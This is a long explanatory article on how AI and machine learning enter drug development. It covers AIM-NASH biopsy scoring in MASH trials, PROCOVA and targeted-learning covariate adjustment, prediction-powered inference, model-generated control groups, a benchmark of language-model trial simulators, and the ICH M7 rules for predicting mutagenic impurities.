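The software counted more responders than the pathologist on every endpoint, but the drugs' effect has to be judged against placebo, and that comparison was similar in both readings. On the primary endpoint, the odds ratio (the odds of responding on the drugs divided by the odds on placebo) was 2.2 in both. Counts elsewhere in the paper imply that, by the software's scores, 17 of 62 treated patients (27%) and 6 of 37 placebo patients (16%) responded. With so few patients, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The reduction in activity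 score was statistically significant in both readings. No endpoint in the table changed from a failure to a success when the software replaced the pathologist.

A 2023 preprint of the work made a much stronger claim in its abstract, that AIM-NASH scoring alone had met endpoints that ATLAS had originally missed. *NAFLD (MASLD)/NASH (MASH)*, a review that appeared days before the final paper in August 2024, repeated the claim. The preprint's abstract did not name the endpoints or give any P-values, and the final paper omits the claim without explaining why. A different statistical test, a different set of slides or a revised model could account for the change, but neither text shows which. The published figures do not support the claim, and they are the better guide because readers can check the claim against them.

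The final abstract instead highlights a result from the continuous scores. Among patients who met the primary endpoint, those on the drugs had a larger fall in continuous fibrosis score than those on placebo (P = 0.02). This compares 17 patients with 6, all selected by what happened after treatment began. Randomisation makes the whole groups comparable, but the responders within them may not be comparable. The result could justify a new trial, but it is weak evidence about whether the drugs worked in this one.

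### Trials in which the two readings differed

FALCON 1, a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, shows a clearer conflict. According to the EMA, the software's scores showed a statistically significant effect on the primary endpoint. The central pathologist's scores showed an effect in the same direction, but it was not significant. The noise argument predicts this pattern for an effective drug, but the pattern can also arise by chance when two imperfect readers score the same slides from a trial of an ineffective one.

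Other re-readings gave mixed results. In a mid-stage trial of resmetirom, a drug that US regulators later approved, the central pathologist found a two-point improvement in activity score in 56% of treated patients and 26% of those on placebo. The software found it in 41% and 19%, a smaller difference. In one semaglutide trial, AIM-NASH showed a steadier rise in response with dose but a smaller effect at the lower doses. In another semaglutide trial, of patients with cirrhosis, the re-reading lowered response rates on inflammation, steatosis and ballooning in both groups but did not change the conclusions. The large final trial of resmetirom succeeded under either reading.

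EMA concluded that the changes went in both directions and that they gave no reason to suspect systematic bias. That is reassuring about the software, but the sample is small and PathAI assembled it. Companies also have more reason to order a second reading after a failed trial than after a successful one. If they mainly re-read failures, published reversals will mostly favour drugs, even if the software is unbiased. ConsultantLive, a medical news site, reported on AI analyses of biopsies from trials of another MASH drug, efruxifermin, and one of those trials had missed its primary endpoint.

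A locked program gives the same image the same score every time, so a sponsor can't rerun it until the score improves. But the sponsor can still choose among endpoints and between whole-number and continuous scores, as the ATLAS paper shows.

### The evidence behind the European and American decisions

PathAI asked EMA to qualify AIM-NASH for future trials and had to provide evidence about its accuracy on many slides. In the main study, pathologists scored about 1,500 biopsies from three finished trials. For the reference standard, two experts scored each slide separately, and a third, who did not know their scores, settled any disagreement. If all three differed, they held a call to reach consensus. Other readings came from pathologists working alone, the software alone, and pathologists who reviewed the software's scores.

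The table shows each method's agreement with the reference as a weighted kappa. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The weighting makes large disagreements count more than small ones.

| Feature | Pathologist alone | AIM-NASH alone | Pathologist with AIM-NASH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.674 | 0.675 | 0.677 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.297 | 0.416 | 0.419 |
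| Ballooning | 0.414 | 0.562 | 0.563 |
| Fibrosis | 0.645 | 0.636 | 0.653 |

The software clearly helped pathologists score inflammation and ballooning, the features on which they are least reliable, but it made almost no difference to steatosis or fibrosis. This weakens the noise argument in trials such as ATLAS, whose primary endpoint depended mainly on fibrosis. The gain is more relevant to MASH resolution, where kappa rose from 0.370 for pathologists alone to 0.532 with the software.

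Many trials already reduce noise by using a panel of pathologists, and the EMA pointed out that AIM-NASH with one pathologist would replace such a panel. Pulaski, Harrison and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of an AI-based pathology tool*, therefore compared assisted readings with the median scores of a second panel. The second panel agreed with the reference panel better than the assisted pathologists did on fibrosis (0.72 against 0.65) and steatosis (0.75 against 0.68), while the assisted pathologists did slightly better on ballooning. All the differences fell within the 0.1 margin the study had set for counting the assisted readings as no worse. But a sponsor that can afford a panel would gain little accuracy from the software and might lose some on fibrosis.

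AIM-NASH has a stronger advantage in consistency. When three laboratories scanned the same slides on separate machines, the software's scores matched 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the feature. Pairs of unaided pathologists in the same research agreed 45% to 70% of the time. Consistency helps a trial measure change because the same standard applies to the first and last biopsy, but it does not protect against a mistake the software makes every time.

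On 27 February 2025, EMA's medicines committee adopted its opinion that sponsors may use AIM-NASH in mid-stage and late-stage MASH trials, both to select patients and to judge primary or secondary endpoints. The software aids a single central pathologist, who checks the sample, looks for other disease and accepts or rejects each score. The opinion covers only slides from one model of scanner and the current, locked version of the software. Major changes to the software may require a new qualification, and sponsors must document even minor ones when they apply for drug approval. EMA also warned that performance can decline as scanners, procedures and patients change, and said that no one has yet found a satisfactory way to manage this.

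The FDA (2025) followed on 8 December, when AIM-NASH became the first AI drug development tool it had qualified. It said that pathologists remain "fully responsible for final interpretation", and claimed only that assisted pathologists agreed with the expert consensus about as well as individual pathologists did. According to PathAI's *A New Path Forward*, the American qualification covers enrolment and primary and secondary endpoints for accelerated approval, the provisional route that Elevidys first took.

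Altimmune plans to use the software in PERFORMA, a late-stage trial of its drug pemvidutide. AJMC (2026) reported that the trial would combine 52-week biopsy endpoints with AIM-NASH, now called AIM-MASH AI Assist. Close Concerns' *Altimmune 1Q26* (2026) reported that the company had sent the final protocol to regulators and expected to start the trial in the second half of 2026. If Altimmune includes the software in the primary analysis, the AI's scores will help decide the result without overriding anything.

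### What the pathologist's veto adds

PathAI says in *More signal less noise* that a human must stay involved so that clinicians can override the software, but the procedure EMA reviewed limits when they can. If the pathologist's own score is within one point of the software's, the software's score stands. A difference of two points or more leads to a rejection, after which a second pathologist reviews the slide and the two try to agree. The pathologist can also reject a slide for poor quality or signs of another disease. EMA leaves the details of what follows a rejection to each trial's protocol, and the FDA's announcement does not mention a two-point threshold.

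In the main validation study, pathologists differed from the software by one point in 15% to 22% of cases, depending on the feature, and by two points in fewer than 2%. So in the great majority of disagreements, the opaque method's score overrides the expert's. One-point differences matter because the fibrosis endpoint requires a change of only one stage. If they occurred independently on a patient's two biopsies, 28% to 39% of patients would have at least one disputed score on a given feature, although many of those disputes would not change whether the patient counted as a responder. Ballooning is scored only from 0 to 2, so a pathologist who sees a few ballooned cells on a slide that the software scores as 0 cannot reject the score, even though MASH resolution requires a ballooning score of 0.

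The restriction is reasonable because pathologists disagree with each other by one point so often that many of their corrections would probably be noise. If pathologists could change any score by one point, the trial would lose much of the consistency that the software provides. Pulaski and colleagues defend the rule on these grounds, as a way to limit individual bias.

The human review adds little independent evidence about ordinary scores. The kappas for the software alone and for assisted pathologists are nearly identical, with the largest difference, 0.017, on fibrosis. Pathologists who used the software on the same slides also agreed almost perfectly with each other, with kappas between 0.91 and 1, but mostly because they were accepting the same scores. A regulator should not treat that agreement as several experts reaching the same conclusion separately.

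The veto is more useful against large failures, such as a badly stained slide, a second liver disease or a new drug that changes tissue in a way that is new to the software. The validation study could not show how well the veto works for such a drug, because its slides came from drugs and patients similar to those in earlier trials. EMA noticed a related risk. If humans score the rejected slides and the AI scores the accepted ones, a drug that causes more rejections would give the two trial groups a different mix of human and AI scores. EMA therefore advised sponsors to plan sensitivity analyses that compare the drug's effect under the two kinds of scoring.

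One-point objections could still serve as a warning even if they cannot change a score. PathAI plans to track how often they occur. If pathologists began to object more often, or always in the same direction, that would suggest that the software had drifted or that a new drug was causing it to misread biopsies. Once the trial ends, sponsors could report these objections separately for the drug and placebo groups with almost no extra work.

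### A better measurement or a different question

AIM-NASH's whole-number scores are meant to measure what pathologists already measure, so in principle all five attributes of the estimand stay the same. But the software's cutoff between two stages may differ slightly from the pathologists'. Pathologists assisted by the software were 9.3 percentage points better than unaided ones at correctly identifying patients with stage 2 or 3 fibrosis, but 8.6 points worse at ruling those stages out. EMA left open whether this was chance or a lasting property of the software. If it is lasting, a trial that uses AIM-NASH will admit some patients a panel would have rejected, which changes the population under study.

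Comparing average changes on a continuous scale goes further and creates a new estimand, because both the variable and the summary measure are different. A conventional trial counts the patients who improved by at least one stage, whereas this comparison measures how far patients moved, including those who moved by a fifth of a stage.

Continuous scores are attractive because MASH changes slowly and whole stages are crude. Two patients at stage 3 may have quite different amounts of scarring, and a drug may help both without moving either to stage 2. Iyer and colleagues acknowledge that a change from 3.0 to 3.2 may not represent the same amount of disease as a change from 4.0 to 4.2, and that nobody yet knows how large a fall in score must be before a patient benefits. The European opinion covers only the standard grades and stages. A sponsor who wanted a continuous primary endpoint would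 have to persuade regulators that small changes matter to patients, which more precise measurement cannot establish.

### Ground truth when the experts disagree

All the kappas above measure agreement with a panel of pathologists, who can be wrong. Pulaski and colleagues found that two panels agreed only moderately with each other on inflammation (0.44) and ballooning (0.53). A program that read every slide perfectly would still disagree with such a panel on some slides, and those correct readings would count as errors. A high or low kappa is therefore limited evidence of accuracy, especially since AIM-NASH was trained on pathologists' scores.

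Pathologists can disagree widely about ballooning. In a study of the overlays, three liver pathologists examined 160 small areas of tissue and reported ballooned cells in 71, 92 and 111 of them. All three saw ballooning in only 65 of the 118 areas where at least one did. The overlay performed well when judged against two of the pathologists and poorly against the third, who identified a group of cells as ballooned that neither the others nor the software did. A majority vote counts the third pathologist as wrong by definition, but it cannot show whether those cells were a sign of disease.

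A biopsy reader can be tested by whether it detects the effect of a drug whose benefit other evidence has established, and AIM-NASH passed this kind of test with resmetirom. In a failed trial the test is circular, because the higher response rate proves the software's sensitivity only if the drug works, which is the point in dispute.

Patients' later outcomes are a better standard. Iyer and colleagues used two earlier trials to test whether continuous fibrosis scores at the start predicted progression to cirrhosis. In pairs of one patient who progressed and one who did not, the patient who progressed had the higher continuous score about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 59% for the software's whole-number stages, and chance would give 50%. The continuous score seems to add some information, but not much. The separation between fast and slow progressors would probably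 be weaker in new patients, because PathAI had used biopsies from these two trials to train the image networks, and the researchers chose the cut-offs between the groups to maximise the contrast in the same data.

That comparison also leaves out the pathologists. To justify an override, researchers would need to show that AIM-NASH predicts cirrhosis, liver failure and death better than the central reader or a panel using the same slides. They would also need to show that a drug's effect on AIM-NASH scores predicts its effect on those outcomes. Companies with accelerated approvals must follow trial patients for years to confirm a clinical benefit, and researchers could test both claims using the stored biopsies from those trials.

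## Machine learning inside the planned main analysis of a trial

AIM-NASH produces the trial's endpoint, so an error in the software can become an error in the trial's result. A model's errors do far less damage when statisticians use it in the primary analysis to predict, from facts recorded before treatment, how each participant would fare without the drug. The statisticians then use these predictions to remove noise from the comparison between the groups. Poor predictions remove little noise, but they do not distort the estimate of the drug's effect. The model is part of the planned analysis, so the trial still has only one main result.

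### How a prediction enters the regression

Patients in a trial get better or worse for many reasons unrelated to the drug, and this variation can hide a real effect. Covariate adjustment accounts for some of this variation by using covariates, which are facts recorded before treatment, such as age or disease severity. For a continuous outcome, such as a test score, statisticians usually use analysis of covariance (ANCOVA), a linear regression of the outcome on the treatment and a few covariates.

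Prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA, condenses many covariates into one prediction. Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2020), in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*, set out the method while working at the company Unlearn.AI. They train a model on past patients who received a placebo or the usual care. They then freeze it and apply it to each trial participant's baseline data, which gives a prognostic score, the participant's predicted outcome without the drug. The last step is an ordinary regression:

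outcome = constant + effect × treatment + slope × prognostic score + error

Treatment is 1 for the drug and 0 for placebo. The model may be a neural network with thousands of inputs, but the regression contains only one number per patient from it. With two groups, the regression's estimate works out as:

estimated effect = difference in average outcome − slope × difference in average score

Suppose patients' scores on a dementia scale worsen by an average of 6.0 points with the drug and 7.5 with placebo, a raw difference of 1.5 points in the drug's favour. The model had predicted 7.0 for the drug group and 7.4 for the placebo group, so by chance the drug group had a slightly better outlook. If the regression slope is 0.8, this imbalance accounts for 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 points, and the estimated effect of the drug is the remaining 1.18.

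Randomisation protects the estimate from bias because chance alone decides who gets the drug. The difference between the groups in average predicted decline is therefore also due to chance, and it averages zero over many repetitions of the trial. Subtracting a multiple of this difference from the estimated drug effect adds no bias, apart from a small error that disappears as trials get larger. If the model predicts 10 points too much decline for everyone, both averages rise by 10 and the difference stays the same. If the predictions are no better than random numbers, their slope in the regression will be close to zero and they will barely change the estimate.

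This argument holds only if every input to the score predates treatment and the developers fixed the model without using the trial's outcomes. A reviewer can check both conditions from a dated, locked file and a list of inputs, without understanding how the model reaches its predictions.

The gain in precision depends on the correlation between prediction and outcome, written ρ. The prediction accounts for a share ρ² of the variation in outcomes, which leaves 1 − ρ². The number of patients a trial needs is proportional to the remaining variance, so:

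patients needed with the score = patients needed without it × (1 − ρ²)

With a correlation of 0.5, ρ² is 0.25, so a trial can enrol 300 patients instead of 400 and have the same chance of detecting the drug's effect. If the sponsor still enrols all 400, an 80% chance of detecting the effect rises to about 90%. The formula assumes that the groups are the same size, with the same spread of outcomes and the same correlation in both. Because the correlation is squared, weak predictions help little. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the number of patients needed by 9%, and a correlation of 0.2 reduces it by only 4%.

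But an opaque model has to be compared with simple adjustment, not just with no adjustment. Schuler and colleagues trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on 6,919 past patients with early Alzheimer's disease. They applied it to a finished trial of DHA, an omega-3 fatty acid, in 402 people. In the historical data, the forest's predictions had a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome, enough to reduce the trial to 321 people. One part of the baseline cognitive test had a correlation of 0.39 on its own. By the formula above, adjusting for that score alone would have reduced the trial to about 341 people, so the forest accounts for only about 20 of the 81 fewer participants.

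The results from the trial data were similar. The margin of error on the main outcome was 2.02 points without adjustment, 1.72 with 37 ordinary covariates and 1.69 with the forest's score added. DHA had no significant effect in any of these analyses. Schuler and colleagues note that statisticians rarely put 37 covariates into a regression, and a single score is a practical way to use that much information. But when a regression already includes the score's inputs, the score can improve it only by capturing something other than straight-line relationships.

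They also simulated trials of 500 patients. When outcomes had a curved relationship to the covariates, adding the score cut the average squared error from 0.051 to 0.017. When the past patients differed from those in the trial, adding the score did no harm but barely helped, with the error falling from 0.050 to 0.049.

### The conditions regulators attach

EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) accepts the method for the primary analysis of mid- and late-stage trials with continuous outcomes. EMA agreed that control of false positives and unbiased estimation are "not dependent on the choice or performance of the prognostic model". It declined to qualify any standard procedure for building the model because it could not foresee whether prediction would succeed in every disease.

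This protection has technical exceptions. A model trained on untreated patients may predict outcomes less well in the drug group, and if the groups also differ in size, the false positive rate can rise. EMA accepts a robust formula for the standard error as the remedy. It also recommends checking whether the result depends on a few patients with extreme scores.

Most of EMA's other conditions concern the decision to enrol fewer patients. A sponsor should show that the score is likely to do better than ordinary ANCOVA, and should measure the score's correlation with the outcome on data not used for training. The past patients need to resemble the future ones, including in the care they received. The trial must also remain large enough for other purposes, such as finding side effects.

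If a sponsor expects a correlation of 0.5 and enrols 300 patients instead of 400, the risk is that the trial will miss a real effect. The table assumes that 400 patients would give 80% power without the score.

| Actual correlation | Patients needed for 80% power | Power with 300 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 80% |
| 0.4 | 336 | 75% |
| 0.3 | 364 | 72% |
| 0 | 400 | 68% |

Statisticians who follow PROCOVA's handbook discount the expected correlation. The discount factor can be close to 1 after extensive testing on outside data, or 0.5 if the developers built and tested the model on the same data. With a factor of 0.5, an expected correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.25, and the trial shrinks only from 400 patients to 375. EMA warned that these factors may not account for every source of uncertainty and advised sponsors to test other assumptions.

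In the United States, FDA's *Adjusting for Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials for Drugs and Biological Products* (2023) allows sponsors to adjust for baseline covariates if they specify the procedure in detail before unblinding. Sponsors may also use earlier studies to build a prognostic index. Linear adjustment remains valid even if the regression poorly describes how covariates affect the outcome. The guidance does not cover machine learning, and the FDA asks sponsors to discuss any plan to let the data select the covariates. Daniel Rubin, an FDA statistician writing in a personal capacity, went further in *Adjusting for covariates in randomized clinical trials for drugs and biological products* (2023). He wrote that an index built by machine learning from outside studies keeps the guarantee of valid inference even if the method is a "black box".

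European regulators' statisticians were less comfortable when they met industry statisticians in May 2026. They considered composite covariates problematic because nobody can interpret them, according to the minutes from EFSPI (2026), a European federation of drug-industry statisticians. They also worried that each company would bring its own, and some doubted that covariates should reduce sample sizes at all. The industry statisticians replied that it was unclear why a score needs to be interpretable if its sole purpose is to improve precision.

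The industry side has the better argument about the drug's average effect, and EMA's own 2022 opinion supports it. Being able to interpret the score would give a reviewer no more reason to believe the estimate. Interpretation matters more when sponsors use the score for other purposes, such as deciding which subgroups benefit. Under PROCOVA's instructions, statisticians should not estimate subgroup effects from the main regression.

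### Planning how to choose a model

PROCOVA needs data on past patients, which may not exist for a rare disease. Targeted learning can do without them because it builds the predictions from the trial's own data. *"Within-trial" prognostic score adjustment is targeted maximum likelihood estimation* (Højbjerre-Frandsen and Schuler, 2025) equates adjusting for predictions built this way with the main technique in targeted learning. An analysis plan is normally meant to prevent anyone from choosing a model after seeing the outcomes. In targeted learning the outcomes do affect which model is chosen, but the sponsor fixes the procedure for choosing it in advance.

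Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Efficiency and Power in Small Rare-Disease Trials*, describe a version for small trials. Three of them work at the FDA, though the paper does not represent the agency's official view. The procedure has four steps:

1. The plan lists the candidate models, the rule for scoring them and the way the computer will divide the patients into subsets, or folds, including the random seed.
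2. The computer leaves out one fold at a time, fits each candidate to the remaining patients and scores it on those left out. It selects the candidate that would give the least variable estimate of the treatment effect.
3. A targeting step shifts the chosen model's predictions until their average error is the same in both groups. Without it, a flexible model that predicted one group too low would pass that error on to the estimated effect.
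4. The computer predicts every patient's outcome with the drug and without it. The average difference between the two predictions is the estimated effect.

A very flexible model can also partly memorise the patients it is fitted to, which makes both its errors on those patients and the uncertainty of the estimated effect look too small. Cross-fitting prevents this by taking each patient's prediction from a model fitted only to other patients. *Automated, efficient and model-free inference for randomized clinical trials* (2024) requires cross-fitting whenever machine learning is used. Under that approach, the sponsor needs to specify only the full set of covariates and the algorithm that will choose among them.

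Zhou and colleagues tested their procedure on simulated trials of 50 patients, modelled on a real trial of arimoclomol for Niemann–Pick disease type C, a rare inherited disorder. The covariates had linear effects on the outcome in one scenario, and two of them had curved effects in the other. Each figure is the share of 1,000 simulated trials in which a real effect was detected.

| Analysis | Straight-line effects | Curved effects |
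|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 36% | 41% |
| ANCOVA with two of the three relevant covariates | 76% | 50% |
| ANCOVA with all three | 88% | 53% |
| Targeted learning | 88% | 57% |
| Targeted learning that also models treatment assignment | 83% | 68% |

The method in the last row looks for chance differences between the patients who received the drug and those who did not, and uses them to correct for patterns the outcome model missed. When the drug had no effect, every method gave false positives in 3.4% to 5.4% of trials, so the extra power did not come from a looser test.

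These results provide little evidence about highly opaque models. The candidates for predicting the outcome were 32 linear regressions and a lasso (a regression that drops unhelpful covariates), all of which a statistician can interpret. Zhou and colleagues recommend that small trials rely mainly on such simple candidates. The covariates in their simulations were also unusually informative. In the straight-line scenario, the best adjustment removed about 72% of the variance, a reduction few real trials are likely to achieve.

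Targeted learning has nevertheless been used outside simulations. Balzer, van der Laan and Petersen (2025), in *Machine learning to optimize precision in the analysis of randomized trials*, report that it was used in the prespecified primary analysis of eight trials published between 2022 and 2024. They unblinded the results live on a video call with colleagues, which left little opportunity to try a different model before others saw them.

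### Correcting predictions with a few real measurements

A similar correction works when a model has produced a value for everyone but a trusted method has measured only some of them. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023 as prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form:

estimate = average prediction among unmeasured cases + average of (true value − prediction) among measured cases

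The second term estimates the model's average error and removes it. The measured cases must be a random sample of the same population, for the same reason PROCOVA needs randomisation.

A liver trial could use this method with biopsy-reading software. Suppose the software assesses the slides of all 1,000 patients in the drug group, and a panel of pathologists also assesses a random 200. The software classifies 30% of the other 800 as responders. Among the 200 that both assessed, the software classifies 31% as responders and the panel classifies 27%. The software therefore overestimates the response rate by about 4 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 30 − 4 = 26%.

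If the predictions are poor, this simple version can be less precise than the panel's readings alone. Statisticians avoid that by multiplying the predictions by a weight, which has the same job as the slope in PROCOVA. With n measured cases, N unmeasured ones and the best weight, the variance is:

variance = variance from the measured cases alone × (1 − ρ² × N / (N + n))

When N is much larger than n, this factor is close to PROCOVA's 1 − ρ². If the software's readings have a correlation of 0.8 with the panel's in the biopsy example, the factor is 1 − 0.64 × 0.8 = 0.488. The 200 panel readings then give about as much precision as 410 would without the software.

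Doing this separately in the drug and placebo groups also deals with the danger, described earlier, that a drug might change liver tissue in a way the software systematically misreads. The panel's sample would reveal the error and let the sponsor correct the average for it, but this would not correct the pathologists' own errors.

### Fifty completed trials

In February 2026, *How should covariates be handled in randomized trials?* (Shao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reported little advantage for flexible algorithms. The team used patient-level data from 50 published trials with 29,094 participants to make 574 comparisons between treatments, 445 on continuous outcomes and 129 on yes-or-no outcomes. For each comparison, they ran an unadjusted analysis, several standard regressions and two related machine-learning methods, targeted learning and debiased machine learning. Both machine-learning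 methods could draw on random forests and other flexible models.

They tried each method with every available covariate, with the three most strongly related to the outcome, and with a short standard list, such as age, sex and the baseline value of the outcome. Their main measure was the reduction in the variance of the estimated effect. The median reduction across all methods was 13.3% for continuous outcomes and 4.6% for yes-or-no outcomes. A 13.3% reduction corresponds to a correlation of about 0.36 under PROCOVA's formula.

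Machine learning brought no further gain in precision. It was nearly as precise as ordinary regression in large trials and generally less precise in small ones. ANCOVA never failed to return a result, but with yes-or-no outcomes, debiased machine learning failed in 8% to 12% of analyses and targeted learning in 3% to 4%, often because too few patients had the outcome.

Shao and colleagues also measured how often adjustment made a non-significant result significant, or the reverse. These are the figures for continuous outcomes:

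| Method | All covariates: gained / lost significance | Standard list: gained / lost significance |
|---|---|---|
| ANCOVA | 17% / 4% | 6% / 2% |
| Debiased machine learning | 7% / 4% | 6% / 4% |
| Targeted learning | 5% / 3% | 5% / 2% |

The 17% figure may make ANCOVA look better than it is. Nobody knows which of these treatments worked, so a newly significant result could be a discovery or a false positive. One of the trials had 38 participants and 21 covariates. A regression with that many covariates can fit the data so closely that it understates the uncertainty, and Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the type of standard error they used can be inaccurate in small samples. Cross-fitting guards against this problem, which may explain part of the gap. With the standard list, where overfitting is less of a concern, the three methods are nearly equal. It is therefore safer to conclude that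 machine learning did not beat simple regression than that it did much worse.

The comparison has other limits. The 50 trials came from public archives and are not a representative sample, and many of the 574 comparisons share the same patients. The researchers did not tune the algorithms extensively, and they left out patients with missing outcomes. They also trained each model on data from the same trial it was used to analyze. PROCOVA uses a model trained on past patients, often thousands of them, so this study does not test it. The study also used short tables of baseline facts, so its result does not settle what AI can add when the data are images, as in breast screening.

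The table also shows why the plan has to specify the adjustment. Adjusted and unadjusted analyses of the same trial can lead to different conclusions about whether a drug worked, even if both are simple.

### When predicted patients replace the control group

Some companies want to use predictions in place of a control group. Everyone in the trial receives the drug, and a model predicts the outcomes they would have had without it. The estimated effect is the average outcome minus the average prediction. With no control group in which the model's errors could cancel out, any systematic error in the predictions biases the estimated effect by the same amount.

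Suppose a useless drug is tested in 200 patients, and the model predicts 1.5 points too much decline because usual care has improved since its training data were collected. Suppose also that the difference between each patient's actual and predicted outcome has a standard deviation of 8 points. The drug will appear to have a statistically significant benefit in about 76% of such trials. With 800 patients, it will do so almost every time, because a larger trial reduces random error but does not reduce the model's error.

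Unlearn makes the same distinction in its marketing. According to its *Not every use of AI in trial analysis carries the same risk* (2026), prognostic adjustment gives a valid estimate even if the model predicts poorly, while predicted control groups offer "no guarantee of unbiased estimation". Under the FDA's risk scheme, a model that supplies the whole control group would have high influence on the decision. Sponsors may still consider the risk worth taking if a disease is too rare or deadly for a placebo group to be practical, but they then need strong evidence that the predictions are accurate.

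Some AI systems go further and simulate both groups, to predict what a drug will do before anyone runs the trial. In November 2026, Koyun (2026), in *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?*, tested whether their apparent accuracy has anything to do with the drug. Koyun assembled 9,996 comparisons between a treatment and a control from 7,207 trials with results on the American registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Each system made its predictions twice, once with full information about the trial and once with the treatment's name and description removed. The score is:

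interventional skill = 1 − (squared error with the treatment shown / squared error with it hidden)

A score of 0 means that knowing the treatment did not help. The main test covered 878 comparisons with yes-or-no outcomes, all from results posted in 2023 or later.

| System | Error removed, treatment hidden | Error removed, treatment shown | Interventional skill (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
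| Model trained on the registry | 30% | 21% | −0.12 (−0.21 to −0.05) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46% | 57% | 0.20 (0.08 to 0.31) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29% | 35% | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 40% | 0.08 (0.00 to 0.15) |

The two middle columns compare each system with a constant guess, the average effect in earlier trials. Every system beat that guess, but this doesn't show that they all used the treatment to predict its effect. The registry-trained model did better without knowing the treatment, so its accuracy came from facts such as the disease, the endpoint and the type of control group. Claude Sonnet 5, a language model from Anthropic, did use the treatment. Koyun swapped the descriptions of the two groups in a version of the test that also included labels from the posted results, and the model's predicted effect changed direction in 86% of cases.

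The scores probably understate what the language models know about drugs, because the rest of a protocol often reveals the treatment. Haiku could still identify the class of drug 45% of the time when the drug's name was hidden. Exposure to published results during training could instead inflate the scores. Llama's skill was 0.01 on 217 comparisons from trials that finished after its training data ended, but the interval, from −0.10 to 0.12, was too wide to show whether such exposure had raised its scores on other trials. More capable models may do better on the same test.

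Sonnet's uncertainty estimates were also poor, with its 90% intervals containing the actual result only 70% of the time. Predicting the outcome in a single group of patients is more relevant to simulating a control group, and the registry-trained model removed at most about a quarter of the error on that task across 4,177 groups. Koyun concludes that the results are evidence against using registry-trained simulators to replace or shrink control groups, and that no such model should influence a trial's design without a planned comparison against patients given the control treatment at the same time.

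## Drug impurities: two prediction methods and a rule for when they disagree

In 2014, regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States adopted a rule for handling conflicting predictions about whether an impurity in a medicine can damage DNA. Companies make one prediction with rules written by experts and another with a statistical model. If the two conflict, the company has to limit the impurity as if it were dangerous, test it on bacteria, or document a good reason to dismiss the warning.

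The current version of the rule is in ICH's *Assessment and Control of DNA Reactive (Mutagenic) Impurities in Pharmaceuticals* (2023), known as M7. ICH is the international council through which drug regulators agree on technical standards. Manufacturers make drugs from reactive chemicals, and traces remain in the product. Some are mutagens, which mutate DNA and might therefore cause cancer at low doses. M7's default limit for long-term treatment is 1.5 micrograms a day, which corresponds to a theoretical extra lifetime cancer risk of 1 in 100,000. ICH calls this figure "highly hypothetical" and expects the real risk to be much lower.

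The standard laboratory check is the Ames test, in which bacteria can form colonies only if they mutate. Technicians use at least five strains, and a positive result in any one of them classifies the chemical as a mutagen, according to *Establishment of an Integrated Model for Predicting Compound Mutagenicity*. They run the test with and without liver extract, because the body can turn a harmless chemical into a harmful one. But chemists often cannot isolate enough of a trace impurity to test. M7 was therefore the first international guideline to accept computer predictions in place of a toxicology test when assessing human health, as Honma, Kitazawa and colleagues (2018) note in *Improvement of quantitative structure–activity relationship (QSAR) tools for predicting Ames mutagenicity*.

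Both computer methods predict the result of an Ames test. When they disagree, one must be wrong, and a laboratory can usually find out which.

### How the two methods work

An expert rule-based program searches a molecule for structural alerts, which are fragments that chemists have linked to DNA damage. One alert covers aromatic amines, in which a nitrogen group is attached to a flat ring of carbon atoms. In Derek Nexus, a program from the British company Lhasa, each alert comes with notes on the likely mechanism, tested examples and known exceptions, any of which a reviewer can dispute.

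A statistical program learns from thousands of chemicals with known Ames results which fragments or properties tend to accompany a positive result. Its developers don't specify why those features matter. Lhasa's statistical program, Sarah Nexus, displays a confidence score and the most similar chemicals in its training data. Other statistical programs use neural networks.

M7 limits how opaque either program can be. EMA's *ICH M7(R2) Questions and Answers* (2023) sets five conditions. Developers must train the model on standard Ames data, disclose the algorithm, define the model's domain (the kinds of chemical it can predict reliably) and demonstrate its accuracy. They must also address whether there is enough information to judge if a prediction makes chemical sense. A neural network can meet the accuracy condition more easily than this fifth one.

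### What follows from each pair of predictions

A company first searches for existing test data and turns to prediction only if it finds none. M7 then sorts impurities into five classes:

- Class 1: known mutagens that cause cancer
- Class 2: known mutagens whose cancer risk is unknown
- Class 3: impurities with an alert and no test result
- Class 4: impurities whose alert also appears in the drug itself, or a related compound, that has passed an Ames test
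- Class 5: impurities of no mutagenic concern

The table shows what each pair of predictions leads to. The numbers come from *Principles and procedures for handling out-of-domain and indeterminate results* (Amberg, Andaya and colleagues, 2018), which compared predictions with Ames results for 15,886 compounds from drug companies' private collections. The table leaves out less common combinations and those in which a program gave an indeterminate answer.

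| Expert rules | Statistical model | Compounds | Share that were mutagens | Default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 7,978 | 8.1% | Class 5, no further testing |
| Positive | Positive | 1,253 | 59.7% | Class 3, limit or test |
| Positive | Negative | 499 | 37.5% | Class 3 unless experts overturn the alert |
| Negative | Positive | 353 | 24.7% | Class 3 unless experts overturn the alert |
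| Negative | Outside domain | 2,027 | 11.8% | Expert review before clearance |
| Outside domain | Outside domain | 1,558 | 11.8% | Expert review, or limit or test |

A company with a class 3 impurity can keep it below the limit or run an Ames test. A negative result from a properly conducted test overrides any prediction and moves the impurity to class 5, while a positive result moves it to class 2. If the company then cannot keep the impurity below the limit, it can test for mutations in animals, and a sound negative result clears the impurity despite the positive Ames test.

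Expert reviewers can overturn a prediction in either direction if they give a rationale. They may compare the impurity with similar chemicals that laboratories have tested, consider whether it could react with DNA, or run another model. For example, one statistical model could not assess cyclohexyldiphenylphosphine because its training data lacked the phosphorus group. The rules gave no alert and two similar chemicals had tested negative in Ames tests, so reviewers put it in class 5.

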